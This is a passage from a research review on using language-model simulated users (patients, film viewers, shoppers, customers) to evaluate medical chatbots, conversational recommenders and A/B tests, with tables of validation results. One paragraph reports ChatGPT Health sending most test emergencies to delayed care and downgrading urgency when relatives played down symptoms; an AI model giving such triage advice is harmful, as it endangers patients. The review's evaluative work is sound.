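*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, with 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China. The chatbot, PreA, took each patient's history and wrote a report for the specialist. Patients who used it without help from staff had consultations 28.7% shorter than those who didn't use it, and staff help made no measurable difference. So patients can evidently give a chatbot enough information to be useful to a doctor. The main outcomes were consultation time and ratings by patients and doctors, not whether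 patients understood what was wrong with them.

Before the trial, Tao and colleagues used a simulated experiment to choose between two versions of PreA, one designed with local patients and staff and the other also fine-tuned on local medical dialogues. The first version did better in the simulation, and only that version went into the trial. The trial therefore shows that the chosen version works, but it didn't test whether that version is better than the fine-tuned one, as the simulation had indicated.

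Evidence is more limited on whether and where people seek care, the decision that Bean and colleagues' participants had to make. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of published research, found that studies of symptom assessment mostly measured what people said they thought or intended, and seldom what they did. Cheng (2026), writing for the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues that looked at patients' actual care as well as their intentions. Cheng reports that patients used healthcare more appropriately after an AI assessment of their symptoms. This finding may not apply to general chatbots, since the patients used a dedicated symptom-assessment platform.

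A newer product also misjudged urgency, in a test that involved no patients. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, and *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test of its advice on how quickly to seek care. According to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), ChatGPT Health directed more than half of the emergencies to care within 24 to 48 hours instead of the emergency department. In borderline cases, its advice changed, mostly towards less urgent care, when friends or family had played down the symptoms. Real patients may well mention such remarks, which a simulated patient working from a list of symptoms would probably leave out.

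Newer assistants seem better at getting information from patients, but it is unclear whether patients now make better use of the answers. Neither AMIE's study nor PreA's trial was designed to compare its patients with simulated ones.

### What researchers check simulated patients against

Many researchers check that a simulated patient sticks to its assigned case. *VeriSim* (2026) deliberately makes simulated patients communicate less clearly, and its two evaluators found no invented symptoms or contradictions of the case in 93.3% of the conversations they judged. For *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026), a language model judged 96.6% of 8,210 medical details accurate. A simulated patient has to get its facts right, but Bean and colleagues' participants mostly failed by leaving out true facts and not taking up good suggestions.

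Other researchers ask doctors whether a simulated patient seems real. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three doctors compared replies from an ordinary simulated patient and one designed to be vaguer. They preferred the vaguer patient in 46.3% of 41 scenarios and the ordinary one in 24.4%. Vagueness is an improvement, but to predict the result of a trial, a simulated patient would have to be vague about the same things as people, and about as often.

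Comparing simulated conversations with human ones is a stricter check, but the humans are often actors. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 21 transcripts in which actors played patients with breathing problems. Ten models received the clinician's lines from each transcript and wrote the patient's replies. The actors averaged 12.9 words per reply, and the models averaged between 11.8 and 89.7. All ten models kept closer to the clinician's question than the actors did and used fewer fillers and hesitations. Across all the models combined, replies were emotionally neutral 18 percentage points less often than the actors' replies.

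GPT-4o came very close to the actors in length, at 11.8 words, yet it was also the simulated patient that failed to predict which conditions people would name. The prompts differed, so this isn't a direct test, but it is another reason not to treat natural-looking messages as evidence of accurate results. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues note that they haven't checked their measures against the judgment of clinicians or students. They also fix the clinician's side of the conversation, so they can't test what happens when a patient's omission misleads an assistant.

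*DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring what a patient learns from a conversation. An assistant explains a hospital discharge plan to one of 320 simulated patients, who differ in personality, education, health literacy and memory of their medical history. The patient then answers questions about the plan. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 0.72 out of 1. Its score fell from 0.80 with neutral patients to 0.53 with distrustful ones.

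Two emergency doctors talked to 48 of these simulated patients and agreed at least 91% of the time that the patients matched their descriptions. This supports the portrayal but not the comprehension score, because the simulated patient has access to the whole conversation when it answers, whereas a real patient has to remember it. A second model corrects the simulated patient when it strays and normally lets the session end only once the assistant has covered every required topic, but a tired real patient may leave sooner.

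Jang and colleagues say they haven't validated the test against real patient education, and describe it as a screening step before testing with people. That use is reasonable, because an assistant that can't explain a plan to a patient with perfect recall is unlikely to do better with one who forgets half of it.

Researchers could test a newer simulated patient directly without running another trial. Bean and colleagues have published their scenarios and data, so researchers could run it on the same ten scenarios and compare its success on each with people's. They could do this at least with Llama 3, whose weights are public.

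## Conversational recommendation with simulated shoppers and viewers

A conversational recommender suggests items, such as films or shoes, through dialogue. The user says what they want, then accepts each suggestion, refuses it or explains what is wrong with it. Whether a recommendation is good depends on who is asking, whereas a medical case has a right answer. Simulated users for testing such a system therefore need tastes that vary about as much as real customers' do.

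### Simulated viewers' tastes

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Generative User Simulators for Conversational Recommendation* (Yoon, He and colleagues, 2024) compared three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and text-davinci-003) with real film viewers on five tasks. The models chose films to talk about, said whether they liked a film, described what they thought of it, asked for recommendations, and accepted or rejected suggestions. The human data came from reviews, ratings, Reddit threads and recorded conversations. The models are now old, so the kinds of error matter more than the exact scores.

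On the first task, the simulated viewers kept mentioning the same popular films. Yoon and colleagues measured variety by entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of all mentions that go to film $i$. Mentions with entropy $H$ are as varied as an even choice among $2^H$ films. Reddit users' mentions had an entropy of 11.73, equivalent to about 3,400 films. When GPT-4 was told only to pretend to be someone like "Mr. Li", its mentions had an entropy of 4.78, or about 27 films. Adding to the prompt films that a real person had mentioned and the time of the post raised this to 9.50, or about 720 films. Despite this big improvement, these simulated viewers would still test a recommender too little on obscure films.

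For the second task, 100 simulated viewers said whether they liked each film, and the researchers compared the share who did with the film's average rating from real viewers. For frequently rated films, the correlation was 0.18 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 for GPT-4. The correlation was undefined for text-davinci-003 because all its simulated viewers liked every film. Telling each viewer how picky to be raised GPT-4's correlation to 0.75. This shows that the simulated viewers as a group can tell good films from bad ones, but not that any one of them has consistent tastes, such as loving slow science fiction and hating musicals, which a recommender has to discover.

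The simulated viewers' requests were also too general. One real person who mentioned *Taxi Driver* and *Joker* asked for more films about extreme loneliness or depression. GPT-3.5, given the same two films, asked for a "gripping psychological thriller". Far more films fit the second request, so it is easier to satisfy.

On the last task, GPT-4 chose a relevant recommendation over a random one 91% of the time. Text-davinci-003 did so 81% of the time, but only 66% when the recommendations came with explanations. Yoon and colleagues suggest that the explanations made bad recommendations more persuasive. If so, a recommender that gives persuasive explanations for the wrong films would score too high with a simulated user like this.

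None of these tasks involved a conversation with a recommender, so they can't show how much the errors change a test result. An older study, *Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems via User Simulation* (Zhang and Balog, 2020), reported a high correlation between simulated and human assessments. But it tested only three recommenders, and its simulated user predates large language models.

The choice of simulated user can affect how recommenders rank. In a case study for *UserSimCRS v2*, several simulated users talked to five film recommenders. On one dataset, the recommender IAI MovieBot came last for user satisfaction with a rule-based simulated user (1.5 out of 5) and first with one of the language models acting as the user (2.5). The case study had no human participants, so it cannot show which ranking is closer to the truth.

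### When the simulated user gives away the answer

Researchers often give the simulated user a target that the recommender can't see, such as a particular film, and count a success when the recommender suggests it. *Rethinking the Evaluation for Conversational Recommendation* (2023) introduced a widely discussed version of this test called iEvaLM. Each test starts from a recorded conversation between two people, then a language model that knows the target takes over as the user.

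Zhu, Huang and Sang (2024) found in *How Reliable is Your Simulator?* that the recorded conversation sometimes already mentioned the target item's title, and that the simulated user sometimes revealed it. The recommender could then succeed by repeating the title.

The table shows how often the target film was among a recommender's top ten suggestions on ReDial, a set of conversations about films. The first three recommenders are research systems. The second column leaves out conversations in which a leak led to a success. The third uses a new simulated user that is given the film's attributes but not its title, and that responds differently to small talk, questions and recommendations.

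| Recommender | Original test | Without leaked successes | User doesn't know the title |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBRD | 0.229 | 0.143 | 0.170 |
| BARCOR | 0.190 | 0.187 | 0.205 |
| UniCRS | 0.454 | 0.245 | 0.284 |
| ChatGPT | 0.539 | 0.271 | 0.490 |

The second column probably overcorrects. It drops the successes that followed a leak but keeps the failures, and some of those successes would have happened without the leak. The third column avoids this problem, but it still includes leaks from the recorded conversations. ChatGPT's score falls by half with the correction in the second column and by only 9% with the one in the third, so the size of the inflation is quite uncertain.

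The effect on the ranking is clearer, since KBRD beats BARCOR in the original test but loses to it under both corrections. Leakage raises some scores more than others because some systems are better at exploiting a title in the conversation. Zhu and colleagues write that KBRD is the worst of the four once they exclude leaks. That is true of the top ten suggestions, but on this dataset KBRD stays slightly ahead of BARCOR in the top fifty.

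They also found that a large share of the successes came on the recommender's first turn, before the simulated user had said anything. In those cases, the test measured how well the recommender reads an old conversation rather than how well it conducts a new one.

Researchers have since tried to stop the leaks. *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (2026) describes a filter that replaces the target's name in every message. In *Interplay* (2026), the simulated user gets the target's attributes but not the item itself, and the researchers count how often it accepts a wrong item first. Neither method prevents a simulated user from listing so many attributes that only one film fits. *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) still names leakage and excessive acceptance among the main problems of prompted simulated users, though the leaked items it describes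 come from the user's history.

Even without leaks, a hidden target turns the conversation into a guessing game. In *Re2A* (2026), a session succeeds only if the recommender finds the exact target, and the simulated user continues for up to 20 turns. A real shopper might buy any of several pairs of boots, or leave after three bad suggestions. The test can show whether a system can find a particular item from a description, but it is weak evidence of whether customers would be satisfied.

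### A good recommender and a deliberately bad one

In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) let people look for things they liked instead of giving them a target. They paid 897 participants to shop for clothes and shoes by chatting with a recommender, and collected 4,146 conversations. At each turn, the recommender showed up to 12 products and a written reply. Afterwards, participants reviewed the conversation and reported how they had felt at each turn and how likely they would have been to buy something.

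The researchers randomly sent about 80% of the shopping tasks to a good recommender and 20% to a bad one, without telling the participants. They instructed the bad recommender to misread keywords slightly, pursue side issues and add irrelevant facts, and they also made its product search worse. When a simulated shopper wanted sneakers for everyday wear, the bad recommender brought up the history of plimsolls.

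On scales from 0 to 1, people reported satisfaction of 0.38 with the good recommender and 0.23 with the bad one, while their frustration rose from 0.06 to 0.16. Acceptance of recommendations was 10.8% lower with the bad recommender, but Meshi and colleagues report that this difference was not statistically significant. The bad recommender clearly annoyed people, but its effect on their decisions is less certain.

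The researchers also used the participants' own reports to test whether a language model can tell from a transcript how a user felt. Kendall's τ between the model's ratings and participants' reports was only 0.165 for satisfaction and 0.168 for frustration. Other people who read the transcripts did no better, at 0.155 and 0.12, but the model and these readers agreed with each other fairly well (0.579 and 0.485). The model is therefore a reasonable substitute for a human observer, but not for asking the customer. It also exaggerated the difference between the two recommenders. Because the researchers used the same model to rate the simulated shoppers, their frustration results show only how frustrated those shoppers seemed.

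### Averages and human-likeness

Meshi and colleagues built three simulated shoppers from Google's Gemini models. The prompted shopper received instructions, such as to keep its messages short and to leave if it was too annoyed. The example-based shopper also received the three most similar human conversations before writing each message. The researchers fine-tuned the third shopper on the human conversations. Each shopper had 300 conversations with each recommender.

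The first of three checks compares simulated and human conversations on 11 measures, such as length and how often the user accepts a recommendation. For each measure, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic gives the distance between the two distributions, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. For length, it is the largest difference, at any turn, between the share of human conversations that have ended by then and the share of simulated ones. The table gives six of these distances for the good recommender. Its "People" column compares two random samples of human conversations.

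| Measure | People | Prompted | Example-based | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 0.033 | 0.791 | 0.343 | 0.622 |
| Words typed | 0.045 | 0.461 | 0.419 | 0.230 |
| Turns with a question | 0.021 | 0.442 | 0.242 | 0.098 |
| Stating a preference | 0.017 | 0.250 | 0.097 | 0.267 |
| Accepting | 0.095 | 0.305 | 0.197 | 0.183 |
| Rejecting | 0.029 | 0.084 | 0.088 | 0.105 |

The example-based shopper was closer to people than the prompted one on 9 of the 11 measures, and the fine-tuned shopper was closer on 8. Real conversations help, but both shoppers were still much further from people than people were from one another, particularly in conversation length.

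For the second check, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish human conversations from simulated ones. A conversation's human-likeness score is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a person took part in it. The classifier was right 99% of the time, and the simulated shoppers' average score was 0.004 out of 1. Even a simple program that used only single words and pairs of words was right 92% of the time.

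Every simulated shopper scored so close to zero that the scores don't show which is best. The researchers learned more by training a classifier on one kind of simulated shopper and testing it on another. A classifier that had learned to detect the prompted shopper labeled the fine-tuned one as human in 96% of its conversations, while a classifier trained on the fine-tuned shopper detected the prompted one in 96% of its conversations. The fine-tuned shopper evidently lacks the prompted one's most obvious faults but has subtler ones.

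Failing this check may not make a simulated shopper less useful. Zerhoudi (2026), in *SimEval-IR*, tested simulated users of search engines and found almost no relationship (a correlation of 0.09) between how easily a classifier could detect them and how well they ranked the engines. Differences in how far down the results they clicked had a stronger correlation with ranking performance (-0.43). This is weak evidence, because the 48 data points came from only four simple simulators on two datasets, and the search engines were artificial. But it agrees with Bernard and Balog's earlier finding that the most lifelike simulator doesn't necessarily predict performance best.

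### Counterfactual validation

The third check is the most relevant to testing before release. Meshi and colleagues call it counterfactual validation, and it works as follows:

1. Collect human conversations with two recommenders that behave differently, assigning people at random so that the two groups are comparable.
2. Build the simulated shopper using only the conversations with the first recommender.
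3. Have it talk to the second recommender.
4. Compare its behaviour with that of the people who used the second recommender, and check whether it changed in the same way as people's did.

A developer about to release a new version of a conversational recommender has conversations with the old version, but needs to know how people will react to one that nobody has used. A simulated shopper might reproduce the old conversations perfectly because it has learned what usually comes next, such as a thank-you after the second suggestion. If it still says thank you when the suggestions are terrible, a version that customers hate will pass the test. Checking the simulated shopper against more conversations with the old version wouldn't reveal this problem.

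These distances show how far each of the three simulated shoppers was from people when talking to the bad recommender. The example-based and fine-tuned shoppers had learned only from conversations with the good recommender.

| Measure | Prompted | Example-based | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 0.872 | 0.649 | 0.436 |
| Words typed | 0.755 | 0.557 | 0.154 |
| Turns with a question | 0.333 | 0.083 | 0.055 |
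| Stating a preference | 0.838 | 0.500 | 0.243 |
| Accepting | 0.201 | 0.102 | 0.015 |
| Rejecting | 0.115 | 0.028 | 0.088 |

The prompted shopper did worst on all six. In *ConvApparel*, a blog post about the study, Meshi and Goldman (2026) report that it stayed "unnaturally polite and patient" with the bad recommender. Like people, the other two simulated shoppers seemed more frustrated with the bad recommender than with the good one and accepted fewer of its recommendations.

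In the figures published by Meshi and colleagues, the fine-tuned shopper was closer to people than the example-based one on 8 of the 11 measures, and its acceptances, total words and questions did not differ significantly from people's. But they write in the text that the example-based shopper generalized better, with a smaller distance on 8 measures. They also reverse the comparison for the good recommender, where the example-based shopper was closer on 7 measures and the fine-tuned one on 3, so the two descriptions may have been swapped.

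Another result is a reason for some caution about the fine-tuned shopper. A version trained on conversations with both recommenders behaved less like people when it used the bad recommender than the version trained without any of that recommender's conversations (a distance of 0.673 compared with 0.436 for number of turns, for instance). More relevant data shouldn't make a simulated shopper worse, and Meshi and colleagues don't report repeating the training, so part of the difference between methods could be luck.

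The distances also don't include the one between people using the good recommender and people using the bad one, which readers need to judge what a score of 0.015 means. If people behaved almost the same way with both recommenders on some measure, a simulated shopper could get a low distance without adapting at all. This may be true of acceptance, where the human difference was not significant.

The researchers also ran the test in reverse, showing the example-based shopper only conversations with the bad recommender before testing it with the good one. It was closer to people than the prompted shopper was on 9 of the 11 measures, so its advantage doesn't depend on the direction of the change. There were too few conversations with the bad recommender to fine-tune a shopper on them.

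### Four unfamiliar recommenders

A test with one good and one bad recommender is easier than the comparisons developers usually make, which are between more similar versions. Tennenholtz and colleagues therefore collected new conversations in which people discussed footwear with ten more recommenders, each with its own style. They trained simulated shoppers on nine recommenders and tested them on four others.

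Some shoppers carried a label based on how an old conversation ended, "ends frustrated", which is the practice that Tennenholtz and colleagues warn against. Others started with a mood and a rule for how easily it changes, and updated the mood at each turn according to what the recommender had done. This is how often each kind of shopper became frustrated:

| Recommender | People | Labelled "ends frustrated" | Mood updated each turn |
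|---|---|---|---|
| Wordy expert | 13.4% | 77.4% | 14.8% |
| Terse matchmaker | 11.9% | 75.6% | 16.6% |
| Enthusiastic rambler | 8.9% | 75.2% | 11.0% |
| Empathetic listener | 8.1% | 78.0% | 9.8% |

The high rates in the middle column are unsurprising, since those shoppers were labeled as frustrated. The problem is that the rates hardly vary between recommenders, and the highest is for the recommender people found least frustrating. The shoppers with changing moods came within 5 percentage points of the human rate for every recommender. They ranked the expert and the matchmaker in the wrong order, but the human rates for those two are too close to tell apart with this much data.

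A developer can also make these shoppers less patient than average to see which recommenders can handle them. In this test, frustration rose to 38.6% with the expert but stayed at 9.8% with the listener. The researchers didn't recruit a separate group of impatient people, so there are no human figures to compare these with.

This is the best evidence so far that simulated shoppers can predict reactions to an unfamiliar recommender, but the test was fairly easy. The four recommenders differed from the others in their instructions about style, and the simulated shoppers talked to a model trained to imitate the recommenders. Reactions to a new version that searches differently or asks for different information could be harder to predict. The method also requires human conversations with several recommenders, which few developers will have for a new product.

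### Paid participants and pretend purchases

The participants in *ConvApparel* were contractors earning their usual wage who were told to "pretend that you are shopping for yourself". They chose according to their own tastes, which is more realistic than looking for an assigned film. But they accepted a recommendation just by typing that they would like to buy the item, so they never paid for it or found out whether it fit.

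This probably made it easier to say yes, since a mistake cost nothing. Being paid may also have made participants more willing to continue with a bad recommender than a customer who can open another shop's website. Meshi and Goldman add that the researchers had warned participants that the system was an experimental prototype and might perform badly, which could have made them even more forgiving.

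A simulated shopper trained on these conversations would learn the same habits. It could predict too many sales and still pass all three checks, because they compare it with the same participants. Testing its decisions therefore requires records of what customers bought with their own money.

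## Simulated users against records of live systems

Most customers in the records of online shops and streaming services never joined a study, and unlike the participants in *ConvApparel*, they spent their own money. Researchers have used these records to support three claims about simulated users: that they make the same choices as particular customers, that they rank recommenders correctly, and that they predict the results of live A/B tests. A developer deciding whether to release a new version mostly needs the third, which has the least evidence.

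### Matching a viewer's choices

Much of this research builds on Agent4Rec, a simulator that Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *On Generative Agents in Recommendation*. GPT-3.5 simulates 1,000 users for each of three public datasets, MovieLens (films), Steam (video games) and Amazon (books). Each simulated user has a profile based on a real person. The program picks 25 items from the person's history, and the model summarises their tastes. The profile also records how active the person is, how far their ratings depart from the average and how many genres they choose from.

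The simulated viewer gets a page of four recommended films, decides which to watch and rates those. A memory records what it saw, how satisfied it is and how tired it is. The viewer then asks for the next page or leaves, and the program ends the session after five pages. The viewer scores the recommender from 1 to 10 when it leaves.

To check the choices against real ones, the researchers held back part of each person's history. They showed the simulated user 20 items, some from the held-back history and some that the person had never rated, and asked it to pick out the ones the person had chosen. These are the results for films:

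| Films the person had rated | Accuracy | Rated films accepted (recall) | Accepted films the person had rated (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 69% | 75% | 69% |
| 2 of 20 | 62% | 78% | 21% |

Precision would have dropped in the second test even if the simulated viewers had judged each film exactly as before, because the second list had more unrated films to accept by mistake. The figures imply that they did judge films in much the same way, accepting about 36% of the unrated films in the first test and 40% in the second. Zhang, Chen and colleagues instead attribute the drop to the model's tendency to pick about the same number of films from any list.

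The bigger problem is that 40% is high. Refusing every film on the second list would have been right 90% of the time. Some of the apparent mistakes may not be mistakes, since a person may have left a film unrated only because they never came across it. Even so, the simulated viewers seem too easy to please. When a recommender offered them films at random, they watched 31%, while the average real user had rated about 4% of the films in the dataset.

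Training on people's records helps somewhat. In *AlignUSER*, Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026) first trained a small Qwen model to predict which page follows each action. They then had the model try three alternatives to each action a real person took, and trained it on explanations of why the person's choice was better. Accuracy on the harder film list rose to 71%, or 72% with a more elaborate memory.

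Picking the best of several items seems easier than refusing the bad ones. In *PUB* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025), simulated Amazon customers chose one product from lists of ten, each including the one the real customer later chose. The overlap between simulated and real choices was 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the simulated customers chose the right product a little under half the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The overlap was larger for customers with longer histories, so the method works worst for new customers.

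The language model may have been trained on some of the answers, because all these datasets have been public for years. Its training data may include the ratings themselves or reviews by the same people. *AlignUSER* splits the data by date, which keeps later ratings out of the user's profile, but the model's original training data may still include them.

Even without memorizing individual ratings, a model learns which films have a good reputation. Agent4Rec's simulated viewers rarely gave a film one or two stars, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues suggest that they avoided bad films because the model had already learned about them. The researchers also removed every film whose genre the model got wrong, so they tested it only on familiar films. When Bougie and colleagues tested films unfamiliar to the model, every simulator's ratings became less accurate. A shop testing recommendations of new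 products would have the same problem.

### Putting recommenders in order

Zhang, Chen and colleagues next had their simulated viewers use five recommenders, and Bougie and colleagues did much the same in *AlignUSER*. Matrix factorization, MultVAE and LightGCN all learn from patterns in many people's ratings. The table shows the viewers' average satisfaction:

| Recommender | Agent4Rec | AlignUSER |
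|---|---|---|
| Random films | 2.93 | 2.60 |
| Most popular films | 3.42 | 3.28 |
| Matrix factorization | 3.80 | 3.70 |
| MultVAE | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| LightGCN | 3.85 | 3.88 |

Both simulators rank random films last and popular films fourth, as developers would expect without running a simulation. The other three recommenders are close together, and matrix factorization and MultVAE swap places between the two columns. When ranked by the number of films each simulated viewer liked, matrix factorization comes first in both studies. No real viewers used the five recommenders, so the rankings can only be compared with what researchers already believed about them.

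A more realistic simulator, A/B Agent, can view film posters and open a page of details about each film. Each action adds to its simulated fatigue, and it leaves when that fatigue reaches a limit. In *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) had three language models play the user. The table gives the share of recommended films that these simulated users clicked on, followed by two scores based on real users' held-back ratings. Recall is the share of a person's later choices that the recommender had ranked in its top 20, and NDCG also gives credit for ranking them near the top.

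| Recommender | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Recall | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 9% | 23% | 29% | 0.007 | 0.022 |
| Most popular | 19% | 31% | 45% | 0.022 | 0.088 |
| FM | 26% | 36% | 50% | 0.035 | 0.099 |
| AFN | 28% | 43% | 53% | 0.042 | 0.124 |
| DeepFM | 29% | 45% | 54% | 0.043 | 0.113 |

All three models ranked the recommenders in the same order. Ranking by recall gives that order too, and ranking by NDCG differs only in the top two. The results for fashion products were similar. But the click rate depends heavily on the model. GPT-4o-mini clicked on 29% of DeepFM's films and Gemini on 54%, so a developer couldn't use the rate to predict how often customers will click.

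The last two columns, which Zhang, Dong and colleagues label "Real-World", come from real people's ratings but not from a live test. Agent4Rec was built because scores like these often fail to predict how a recommender performs once customers use it. A simulator that reproduces the scores could fail in the same way, and calculating them directly takes much less computation.

Tests with simulated customers can also favour one type of recommender. Ma and colleagues scored seven recommenders on real and simulated purchase records. Four that rely on similarities between customers generally did worse on the simulated records. Two that rely on the order of a customer's purchases did better, as did recommending popular products. They think this is because each simulated customer chooses according to its own personality, so the records lack the shared patterns of real ones. A developer who compares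 different types of recommender on simulated records could therefore pick the wrong one.

### Live tests of a food recommender

Three papers from a research group at Woven by Toyota compare simulated users with live A/B tests: *SimUSER* (Bougie and Watanabe, 2025), *AlignUSER* and *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026). Each uses 55 past tests, and the last two papers describe them in almost the same words, as tests on a large food recommendation platform. The three papers therefore probably share one set of evidence.

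ContextSim, the simulator in *Beyond Offline A/B Testing*, gives a daily schedule to each simulated user, who looks for food at a particular time and place, with a certain budget and level of hunger. For every past test, the researchers simulated each customer using only information from before the test. The simulated users tried each version of the recommender, and the researchers compared the average number of pages they visited with the real average. Each of the three papers reports a higher rank correlation over the 55 tests for its own simulator than for earlier ones.

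A high correlation between outcomes doesn't necessarily mean that a simulator picks the winners. Suppose that two tests had these results (the numbers are invented):

| | Pages visited by customers | Pages visited by simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Test 1, old version | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Test 1, new version | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Test 2, old version | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Test 2, new version | 5.3 | 5.1 |

The simulator picks the wrong version in both tests, yet the rank correlation over the four outcomes is 0.6 because the simulator correctly predicts more browsing in the second test. A developer would learn more from the share of tests in which the simulator picked the right version.

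Bougie and colleagues also used ContextSim to choose settings for a recommender and then deployed them. Customers visited 4.15 pages on average, compared with 3.21 under the original settings and 3.26 under settings chosen using a standard offline score. They also viewed a larger share of the recommendations (58.9%, up from 52.1%). This is better evidence than a correlation with old tests, because the researchers chose the settings before they saw the result.

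But they describe logs collected after deployment, not customers randomly assigned to different settings, so something else may have changed in the meantime. The figures for the settings chosen with SimUSER are identical to those in the 2025 paper, which suggests the deployments happened at different times. More pages could also mean people took longer to find a meal.

The 55 tests belong to a company, and nobody outside it can check how it chose them. A company has little reason to publish tests on which its own simulator failed.

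### Marketing tests at Amazon

Amazon researchers have tried a simpler kind of A/B test, in which two designs compete for clicks or subscriptions. Benomar, Perelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*, showed pictures of the designs to 935 simulated customers, whose profiles a model had written from shopping records. The table shows how often the simulation picked the right direction, in 20 tests of each kind:

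| Question to the simulated customer | Clicks | Subscriptions |
|---|---|---|
| One design at a time, yes or no | 40% | 40% |
| One design at a time, score from 1 to 10 | 40% | 45% |
| Both designs together, yes or no | 45% | 80% |
| Both designs together, score from 1 to 10 | 75% | 80% |

A real customer in an A/B test sees only one design, but simulated customers shown only one did no better than guessing. They apparently can't predict how likely they are to click, although they may be able to pick the better design. Guessing would get 15 or more of 20 tests right only about 2% of the time. That would be fairly good evidence for the last format if Benomar and colleagues had chosen it in advance, but they chose it after comparing four formats on the same tests.

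They also started with more than 90 tests and dropped those without a clear result. This is reasonable when checking a simulator, because an unclear test gives no reliable answer to compare it with. But a developer with a new design doesn't know whether its effect will be clear, so the simulator would probably do worse in practice. An earlier system, SimAB, made up its customers from pictures of the designs. According to Benomar and colleagues, it agreed with 67% of 47 tests.

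Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, included tests with unclear results. They simulated 67 comparisons from past marketing tests, each with 1,000 simulated customers who were modeled on real people from the test and saw both versions. The simulation correctly predicted which version did better 70% of the time. Always predicting the new version would have been right 57% of the time. Most of the real effects were so small that an exact repeat of a live test would agree with the original only 69% of the time.

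Hut and Masoero don't conclude that the simulation is as good as running the live test again, though the result above suggests this at face value, and their other results count against it. The simulated customers tended to prefer the new version, which helps the simulation match live tests when most new versions do better. On a measure that takes confidence into account, the simulation scored 0.70, worse than the 0.75 a forecaster would get by always saying "50-50". When the researchers sorted the results into launch, don't launch and unclear, the simulation agreed with the live test 41% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

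The simulated effects were also several times too large. A developer can't fix this by always scaling them down, because simulated effects can also be too small. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, 2026) found that a model's raw answers recovered only 39% of the human effect in an archive of tests from the news site Upworthy. Both papers report much smaller errors after correcting the model with human data.

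### A shopper's next click

Studies of single choices usually show the simulated user a ready-made list, but *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses records of whole visits to Amazon. The data cover 31,865 sessions from 3,526 customers who had signed up to test a new feature and agreed to data collection. They knew Amazon was recording them, but they were doing their own shopping.

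At each step, the model got the text of the current page and everything the customer had seen and done so far. It then predicted whether the customer would click, search or close the window. A prediction counted as correct only if it named the exact product or button, or the exact words of the search. The best prompted model, DeepSeek-R1, was right 11.9% of the time. A small Qwen model that the researchers had fine-tuned on other sessions reached 17.3%.

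These figures make the model look worse than it is. Another customer looking at the same page would often click on a different product, though the study didn't measure how often, and the model couldn't see the product pictures. The model's typical mistakes are more informative than the percentage. Customers searched 2.8 times per session on average and rarely used filters, while the prompted models stuck to their first search, used filters too much and bought too often. One customer searched for "disney gift" and then for "disney gift card". The fine-tuned model predicted the second search, but Claude clicked on a product.

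The final step of each session tests whether a model can predict if the shopper will buy, the decision a shop cares about most. Only 14% of the sessions ended in a purchase. Lu and colleagues scored the predictions with F1, which combines the share of real purchases the model predicted with the share of its predicted purchases that were real. DeepSeek-R1, the best prompted model, scored 20%. If the test sessions had the same share of purchases, predicting a purchase every time would have scored about 24%, so DeepSeek-R1 was no use for telling buyers from non-buyers. Two fine-tuned models reached 34%, which is still poor.

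Lu and colleagues suspect that models buy too much because developers train and test them on completing tasks. They also think simulated shoppers may already be useful for finding problems with a website, but not for A/B tests, where a small error in the purchase rate can change the result.

*AlignUSER* reports much higher accuracy, with 51% to 53% of next actions correct. Its shopping data came from 51 people who explained their choices as they shopped, so they knew they were in a study. The data also seem easier to predict, since DeepSeek-R1 got 15.7% right on them and Lu and colleagues' own fine-tuned model got 35%. The new training method still appears to be an improvement, but nobody has shown that it would reach 50% with ordinary customers.

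### Customers who don't buy

A participant in a role-play study who has to book a flight can't decide that they don't want one. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, therefore argues that such studies can't test decision fidelity. Chen instead uses records from a Chinese matchmaking service, where an AI sales agent had 2,790 conversations with parents looking for a partner for their adult child, and 793 ended in a payment.

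Chen compared single messages from simulated and real parents. The simulated parent received the real parent's profile and the real conversation up to a certain point, then wrote the next message. Because the real parent had replied to the same conversation, any difference between the two messages must come from the parents and not from what the agent had said. Chen did this at three points in each of 374 conversations, about half of which had ended in a payment.

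A language model then sorted both messages into five stages: resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) and deciding (4). If $h$ is the conversation so far, $u$ the real reply, $\hat{u}$ the simulated reply and $\delta$ the stage number, the bias is

$$D(h) = \delta(\hat{u}, h) - \delta(u, h)$$

In one conversation, the real parent wrote "Busy", which counts as resisting. The simulated parent asked "How much?", which counts as considering, so the bias was +3. Chen averaged the bias within each conversation and then over buyers and non-buyers separately:

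| | Non-buyers, real | Non-buyers, simulated | Buyers, real | Buyers, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Considering | 21.9% | 40.1% | 33.7% | 46.6% |
| Average bias | – | +0.40 | – | +0.09 |

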